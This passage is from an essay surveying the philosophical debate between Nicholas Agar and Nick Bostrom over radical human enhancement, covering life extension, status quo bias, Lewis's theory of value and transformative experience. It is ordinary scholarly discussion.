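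*Truly Human Enhancement* merely refers back to this prediction, as Davies notes, and develops moral objections to life extension instead. Agar argues that healthy, well-off people would not volunteer for dangerous trials of anti-ageing treatments, so researchers would pay the poor and desperate to take part. The reviewer agrees that this would be wrong if it were the only way to develop the treatments. But the objection concerns how people would obtain long lives, which might still be very good for those who had them.

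### Do human values settle the question?

Blackford accepts that almost all human societies value their own survival and security, and that people generally love their children and feel some sympathy for strangers. Beyond this minimum, he sees much disagreement. Many people value understanding the world or doing exhilarating things, but to very different degrees, and some political conflicts within a single society seem permanent. He suggests that Agar would have a stronger case if he appealed to whatever values he shares with his readers.

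Even a longer list of universal values might not favour Agar, because it could include being able to act on the world and a dislike of our present limits. Blackford cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who asked why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Bhattacharya and Simpson similarly suggest that trying to change the conditions of our lives through technology is typically human. Someone could therefore judge entirely by human standards and conclude that she should become posthuman.

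Davies thinks Agar's argument works better if it appeals to personal values. He imagines a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. She has a reason to prevent this because of how important her present values are to her, even though ruthless capitalists are perfectly human and she might be quite happy as one. In the same way, a woman who loves her husband has a reason to refuse an enhancement that would make him boring to her. Davies considers this a reasonable worry about radical cognitive enhancement, but not a decisive one. He points out that some people care less about their relationships or would like to become someone different.

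This version of the argument is more convincing, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that many people have a reason to refuse certain enhancements. Bostrom already accepts something close to this in the case of Mr Bloggs and his wife. The argument does not show that human beings in general should refuse these enhancements.

Falao's more basic objection is that Agar's argument is circular. As he reconstructs it, Agar starts from the fact that we are human, adds that radical enhancement would take away experiences that humans value, and concludes that we should remain human. Falao thinks this assumes what Agar has to prove, that human experiences are worth keeping over posthuman ones. A posthuman could use the same reasoning to argue that it is better to be posthuman. Our ancestors must also have lost experiences they valued as they evolved into us, and we don't regard that as a disaster.

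The charge of circularity seems too strong. A father's daughter's welfare can give him a reason to act even if he can't prove that she is better than other children. Another father can have an equally good reason to favour his own child, and neither is arguing in a circle. Agar can say the same about humans and posthumans. But Falao is right that being human does not, by itself, explain which of our experiences are worth keeping. Agar has to identify what in particular people would lose, and show that it matters more than what they would gain.

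### The reversal test

Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord suspect that people often prefer the human condition only because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The survey offered six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

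The reversal test checks for this bias. When someone believes that raising people's intelligence would have bad consequences overall, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be good. Most people say no. They then have to explain why the present level should be better than anything slightly above or below it. Intelligence could take a wide range of levels, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were the best.

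There is sometimes a good explanation for why a trait is best left as it is. Evolution, for example, has probably given the human heart about the right size for the body. But Bostrom and Ord doubt that the same is true of intelligence, because a larger brain once required scarce food and a larger head made birth more dangerous. Someone might instead object that change is risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that greater intelligence could also help people foresee and prevent disasters. This is a problem for Agar's precautionary principle, because staying as we are may also carry catastrophic risks.

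They also imagine a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage, and a gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than people were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Yet leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned.

This is a strong argument against people who oppose every increase in intelligence, but Agar welcomes moderate enhancement, so he does not have to claim that our present level is the best. Bostrom and Ord also admit that their test gives a less definite answer about very large changes, because it is less surprising for the best level to lie somewhere within a wide range than within a narrow one. They can still ask Agar why the best level should lie near the top of the present human range.

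In *Humanity's End*, Agar replies that our attachment to being human may be rational. Bostrom and Ord described an experiment in which students received either a decorated mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90% refused to swap. Agar observes that we have been human for much longer than the students had owned their mugs, so we should expect to be more attached to our humanity. He says this attachment may make it rational to prefer our humanity to "some objectively superior posthuman state".

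Bostrom and Ord had already accepted that becoming fond of a mug need not be irrational. But they were asking whether enhancement would have good consequences overall, and they thought an ethical judgment should do more than record what people like. Agar's reply is better suited to the question of whether becoming posthuman would be good for a particular person, since what she loves affects what is good for her. But she may find it hard to tell love from habit. The customers who kept their unreliable electricity presumably did so out of habit.

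Agar also accuses Bostrom of focalism, a bias in which people imagining a future event leave out most of the details. Someone who dreams of winning a million dollars thinks about the luxuries and forgets the taxes and the begging letters. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's cheerful descriptions of posthuman life, but it applies equally to Agar's picture of people too frightened to go to the cinema.

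Bostrom and Ord compare enhancement to growing up, as Bostrom did again in 2008. The philosopher Mark Walker used this comparison to challenge Agar, asking whether, if our present values are so important, we should give a ten-year-old a "Peter Pan pill" that would stop her developing. Agar says no, because even children understand that childhood is a stage on the way to adulthood. Adults do not see their lives as preparation for a further stage, and they have settled commitments that children lack. He fears that people who kept enhancing themselves would never have a settled period like this.

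Davies agrees that a settled period is valuable, but he doesn't see why it has to come at the present human level. He imagines an endless beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Anyone who keeps walking will never enjoy it, but people can pick a somewhat arbitrary spot and sit down. Similarly, someone could enhance herself radically and then stop.

Agar returned to the subject in *Dialogues on Human Enhancement* (2023), and he describes a more recent podcast discussion as about the "promise and expected disappointments" of radical life extension. His clearest change of view came in his partial retraction of 2025, where he accepted that people who settle in space may need radical enhancement. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that human values count against becoming posthuman. Wanting to survive and raise healthy children reflects ordinary human values, and for settlers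 in space those values may favour radical enhancement.

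## Do human values already call for posthuman capacities?

In 2007, Bostrom told Agar that human values point people on Earth towards radical enhancement. Agar accepted only much later that those values might lead settlers in space towards it.

### Dogs and Bach

In an earlier paper, Bostrom argued that some posthuman experiences might be valuable for us now, even though our brains can't fully appreciate them. Agar explained the idea in his *Hastings Center Report* essay with an example that Vaccari retells. A man who likes music may not understand or enjoy Bach's Mass in B minor, but the piece may still be among his musical values if he would enjoy it once he was properly acquainted with it. Bostrom wanted to extend this idea to experiences that no human could fully take in.

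Agar objected that dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, yet we don't think this obliges us to adopt their values. In Vaccari's account of the example, posthumans with a highly developed sense of smell might savour the scent of dog excrement, but that would give parents no reason to alter their children to love it too. Agar argued that a better intellect likewise doesn't make posthumans authorities on what we should value.

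In his letter to the journal, Bostrom agreed that posthumans can be wrong about values, and that a brilliant posthuman with keen senses might be morally corrupt. If value is subjective, there is even less reason to defer to them, because their values might not be ours. But he wasn't asking anyone to defer to them. He thought that if we examined our own values carefully, we would find some "whose full realization would require that we possess posthuman capacities".

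This answers the objection about dogs. A perfumer who wishes she could tell more scents apart has a reason to want a better nose that comes from her own love of scents rather than from admiration for dogs. But Bostrom now has to find values that people already hold and show that posthuman capacities would serve them. Vaccari reports that Agar complained that Bostrom's approach tends to subtract values as well as add them, as would happen if the perfumer gained a dog's nose and stopped caring about roses.

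### The quarrel over Lewis

Bostrom cited David Lewis's dispositional theory of value because it allows for values that people don't know they have. Under this theory, humans might already value a posthuman experience, even if only a posthuman could have it.

Agar called this a misreading. He said Lewis was describing the values we have now, not those we might acquire after a frontal lobotomy, decades of heroin addiction or radical intellectual enhancement. According to Agar, Lewis explicitly warns against imagining things in a way that changes what we value. The drunk woman in his example has to imagine driving home with human reflexes. Perfectly rational beings could probably drive faultlessly after any amount of alcohol, but that has no bearing on whether she should drive. Agar thought posthumans' musical tastes were equally irrelevant to human musical values.

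In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". He denies that this makes all our opinions about value automatically true, so Bostrom is right that the theory allows for values we haven't recognised. But the definition refers to what *we* are disposed to value, so a thing isn't a value just because some altered successor of ours would love it. Lewis also denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, though he admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it. His discomfort with that implication fits Agar's view that changing people's dispositions is not a way of discovering what they value.

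Bostrom doesn't deny that the dispositions have to be our present ones, but it's unclear whether we can already have a disposition that would show itself only in a posthuman brain. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A handful of sand is not fragile, although it would break easily if someone first made it into a wine glass. A man who would love Bach after a few months of listening is like the glass, because he already has the disposition. A woman who would love posthuman symphonies only after surgeons had rebuilt her mind seems to lack the disposition now, as the sand lacks fragility.

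On this reading, Agar is more persuasive than Bostrom about art that no human mind could appreciate. Bostrom's use of Lewis is more convincing when an enhancement removes an obstacle to something a person already loves, as when a musician who strains to follow four melodies at once wishes she could follow eight.

Vaccari objects that Bostrom is asking people to treat an unknown as a reason. Someone who has never been kite-surfing can still have reasons to try it: it is safe, and he likes flying and taking risks. He can't give reasons like these for a pleasure that nobody can describe. Bostrom could reply that he cited Lewis only to show that unknown values are possible, and he acknowledged that Lewis's theory faces well-known challenges. But the possibility of such values doesn't give anyone much reason to pursue them.

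### A thousand years without disease

Bostrom's better argument starts from an example Agar gave of a universal value, "the elimination of horrible diseases." Agar had added that there was nothing "spookily posthuman" about reaching a ripe old age without getting cancer. Bostrom replied that avoiding cancer does not stop being desirable after a set number of years, such as seventy.

He then claimed that if lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would rise to about 1,000 years. The letter doesn't include a calculation, but this is the result if everyone has a constant 1-in-1,000 risk of dying each year. A person's chance of surviving one year is then 0.999, her chance of surviving two is 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Adding up her chances of being alive at the start of each year gives her life expectancy:

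1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + 0.999³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 years

Only about 37% of people would reach 1,000. Half would die before about 693, and nearly one in ten before 100.

The calculation assumes that people's risk of death doesn't rise as they get older. It now rises steeply, partly because a fall that bruises a thirty-year-old can kill a ninety-year-old. Reaching Bostrom's figure would therefore require eliminating the frailty of old age as well as lethal diseases. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact number, since a healthy life of 200 years would also be posthuman.

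Bostrom's argument from health doesn't depend on Lewis's theory of value. Bostrom needs only the premises that people value health, that they don't stop valuing it at a certain age, and that human bodies cannot stay healthy for very long. People can accept all three whether they believe in objective values or think value depends on our desires. They also know what good health is like, so they don't have to imagine an experience no human has had.

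The argument is weaker for intelligence. Vaccari points out that even if memory is good in itself, it doesn't follow that more memory is better. He imagines someone whose parents gave him the capacity to be a mathematical genius, but who would rather drink beer and watch soap operas. He may be perfectly happy, but his talent contributes nothing to his happiness. Health is different because someone who is healthy at 300 need only be as healthy as she was at 30.

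### Children, and a house bought unseen

In his reply to the letters, Agar argued that human values conflict, though he did not deny that people value health. If people with indefinite lifespans kept having children, the world could become overcrowded. People who don't care about morality might enjoy having more descendants than Genghis Khan, but everyone else would feel obliged to choose between a very long life and children. Aubrey de Grey chose not to have children, and Agar remarked that it "doesn't seem mad to prefer kids".

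The conflict could be serious. In a stable population, the number of people equals births per year multiplied by the average lifespan. If births continued at the same rate while the average lifespan rose from 80 years to 1,000, the population would eventually be 12.5 times as large. People could avoid this growth and still have children if they stayed fertile and waited centuries, but that wouldn't satisfy a couple who wanted a baby now.

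Agar shows that a reasonable person might turn down a very long life. But he doesn't show that choosing one would be bad for someone who already has children or doesn't want any. Also, overcrowding results from many people living longer, and Bostrom set such social effects aside in his main statement.

Agar also compared Bostrom to a home buyer "prepared to purchase sight unseen", because Bostrom was willing to trade wonderful experiences that only humans can have for ones that only posthumans can have. Agar said that this trade would require a theory on which posthuman experiences are objectively better than human ones, and that Lewis's subjective theory could not meet this requirement.

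The comparison fits someone who would trade her love of ordinary music for pleasures she can't imagine, but not someone offered an extra century of health, which would be more like prolonging the life she already has. Refusing enhancement wouldn't keep that life as it is, either. Blackford notes that we spend only a couple of decades near the peak of our powers. He thinks that any clear decline from that peak resembles death in one respect, because it stops us doing and enjoying what we did before.

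Agar overstated Bostrom's claim when he wrote that Bostrom considered it irrational to reject longer lives and greater intellects. In his letter, Bostrom wrote only that many of us "may have reasons" to develop posthuman capacities, and people can have a reason to do something without being irrational if they decide against it.

### Hughes on the freedom to stay human

James Hughes, the other transhumanist who wrote to the journal, thought that he and Agar largely agreed. According to the IEET's summary of the original essay, Agar had criticised transhumanists for assuming that people who base citizenship on personhood cannot also value being human for other reasons. Agar thought everyone must respect persons, including posthuman ones, but he regarded being human as a local value, one that a person may properly hold without others having to share it.

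Hughes accepted the distinction and drew the liberal conclusion that people should respect one another's choice to value humanness or not. Those who value mortality and human limits, he argued, should not prevent others from seeking longer lives and greater abilities. He admitted that this freedom would need boundaries. He asked when a choice to modify one's own brain amounts to selling oneself into slavery, and whether posthumans should be allowed to remove all their fellow-feeling for humans.

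Agar called solidarity between humans and posthumans worth striving for, but he doubted that people should rely on it. He wrote that a piece of paper with your name on it ought to be enough to protect a pile of money on a street corner, but you would be wiser to use a bank. Posthumans might treat humans the way powerful people have usually treated weaker ones.

Hughes proposes limits on what people may do to each other. These limits don't help someone who is free to become posthuman and wants to know whether it would be good for her.

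### Approval after the change

Such a person might ask how she would feel about it afterwards. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar warns her not to put much weight on the answer. He defines a transformative change as one that alters a person's mental or physical characteristics so much that it "warrants a significant change" in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. If a chess player acquired vastly greater powers, she might rightly find her old victories trivial, but it wouldn't follow that she had been wrong to be proud of them.

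Agar illustrates the danger with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over the minds and bodies of sleeping people. The victims keep their memories but lose the capacity for love, ambition, desire and faith. They feel that life is much better without the pain these bring, and they try to convert everyone else.

Their enthusiasm isn't evidence that the takeover was good for them, because they would have felt it even if the takeover had been bad. Similarly, people who took a pill that made them love whatever it did to them would praise it even if it harmed them. Approval afterwards is evidence of a good result only if the person would probably have disapproved of a bad one.

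Posthumans' sincere and well-informed approval of their lives could show that those lives are worth living without showing that they had gained by giving up human ones. Bostrom thinks paraplegics are the best judges of their own lives, but even if he is right, nobody concludes from their answers that the rest of us would benefit from becoming paraplegic.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise, and also change the standards by which they judge the experience. Someone deciding whether to have one must therefore decide whether to go by her present preferences or those she would have later. Blackford quotes Paul as asking, "Which set of preferences should you be most concerned with?"

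Blackford replies that people make such choices all the time. They have children, join the army, train as doctors or set out to become experts on classical music, knowing that they will come to care about different things. They can do this because their present values are open to change. He adds that societies change their values too, and that our ancestors might have prevented changes we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos, if they had foreseen them.

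Blackford admits that radical enhancement is not quite like these cases, and uses a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard to explain why. A medical student *aspires* to become a doctor. She has met doctors and has at least a rough idea of what they value. A young American who travels around Europe to "find herself" is having an *adventure*, and can't say in advance what she hopes to become. For now, radical enhancement could only be an adventure, because nobody has been through it who could serve as a mentor or role model. He concludes that people should approach it through moderate enhancements, stopping along the way to take stock.

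The first posthumans could become role models, but the body-snatchers problem would apply to their testimony. People considering a career in medicine can learn from those who hated it and left. Similarly, the most useful evidence about enhancement would come from people who could stop a treatment and compare life with and without it, though that may be impossible for the largest changes.

### Growing up and Jane Austen

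Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up, which seems to pose a problem for Agar because children's values change too. In 2014, Danaher challenged Agar on this and related points, and Agar replied in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*.

He wrote that adults have authority over the direction of their lives because they have rational capacities that children lack. Parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however well she argues for it, because her adult self will be better informed and might reject the decision. Children could escape this authority by resolving not to grow up, but most of them want to become adults.

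Agar accepts that, by the same reasoning, if adults expected to undergo radical cognitive enhancement, their future selves would be the proper judges of their present choices. But adults who expect to remain human can ignore an imagined posthuman who regards their love for a spouse, or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen's novels, as worthless. He thinks we care about Austen because of what she tells us about human beings, and that advocates of enhancement underestimate such losses.

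This explains why most adults need not live as if a posthuman were judging them, but it gives little help to someone who is undecided about enhancement. Either decision could end up justifying itself, because her posthuman self will have authority over her present choices only if she decides to be enhanced, and that self may approve of the decision.

Agar's answer also makes the difference between children and adults depend on what they want. Some adults are as eager to become posthuman as children are to grow up. Bostrom's comparison seems fairly good for them, but it is weaker for people who are content with their adult lives. Bostrom could still argue that growing up would benefit even a child who didn't want to, so people may gain from a change they don't look forward to.

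Danaher also asked why people couldn't become posthuman gradually, with each stage keeping a strong link to the one before. Agar replied that dementia is no less undesirable when it comes on slowly. He is right that a gradual change can be bad, but dementia destroys abilities, whereas Bostrom imagines people who gain abilities and keep most of what they had. For the comparison to hold, Agar would have to show that greater intelligence would destroy someone's love of her husband or of Austen.

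Agar saw no such loss for children born posthuman. He wrote that there is "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman", or about being a chimpanzee, but that his own values made it imprudent for him to become either. He thought it reasonable to prefer human children, since posthuman ones might regard their parents as contemptibly primitive. But he said that if having posthuman children were the only way to avoid an apocalypse, people should "go for it".

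Danaher's last challenge was that radical enhancement might be the only way to avoid death. Agar agreed that it can make sense to take one deadly risk to escape a greater one, as when someone jumps from a car heading for a cliff. He also conceded that his argument about identity gives no reason to reject radical life extension.

### How much each of them is claiming

To compare the two positions, it helps to separate three claims:

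- It is permissible to decline radical enhancement.
- Human beings have reason to decline it.
- Human beings should reject it.

In 2007, Agar explicitly defended only the claim that declining radical enhancement is permissible. He suggested some reasons to decline, such as wanting children and enjoying experiences that only humans can have, but he did not yet think that people should reject it in general. He had come to think so by 2010, in *Humanity's End*, and in the 2014 letter he called radical enhancement "prudentially irrational for the vast majority of us".

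Bostrom's thesis that becoming posthuman "could be good" for most people is like the claim that most people could benefit from living in Italy. Someone can accept that claim and still think that people are free to stay at home, that they have good reasons to stay, such as their friends, and even that nobody should go this year because the journey is too dangerous.

So neither of the weaker claims contradicts Bostrom. Agar's claim that people should reject radical enhancement may contradict him, depending on Agar's reasons for it. Bostrom can agree that unsafe medical trials or the threat of posthuman tyranny might make the attempt a mistake, but not that every kind of radical enhancement would leave most people worse off even in good conditions.

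Agar's argument about identity doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, because Agar exempts life extension from the argument and the thesis requires only one posthuman capacity. Even if vastly greater intelligence would be bad for almost everyone, most people might still benefit from 300 healthy years. To deny this, Agar has to rely on his objections to long life itself, such as his prediction that people would become terrified of accidents.

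Bostrom's caution makes his thesis hard to refute but also limits what we can conclude from it. A woman could accept that some posthuman life would be good for her and still have good reason to turn down every enhancement anyone offers her.
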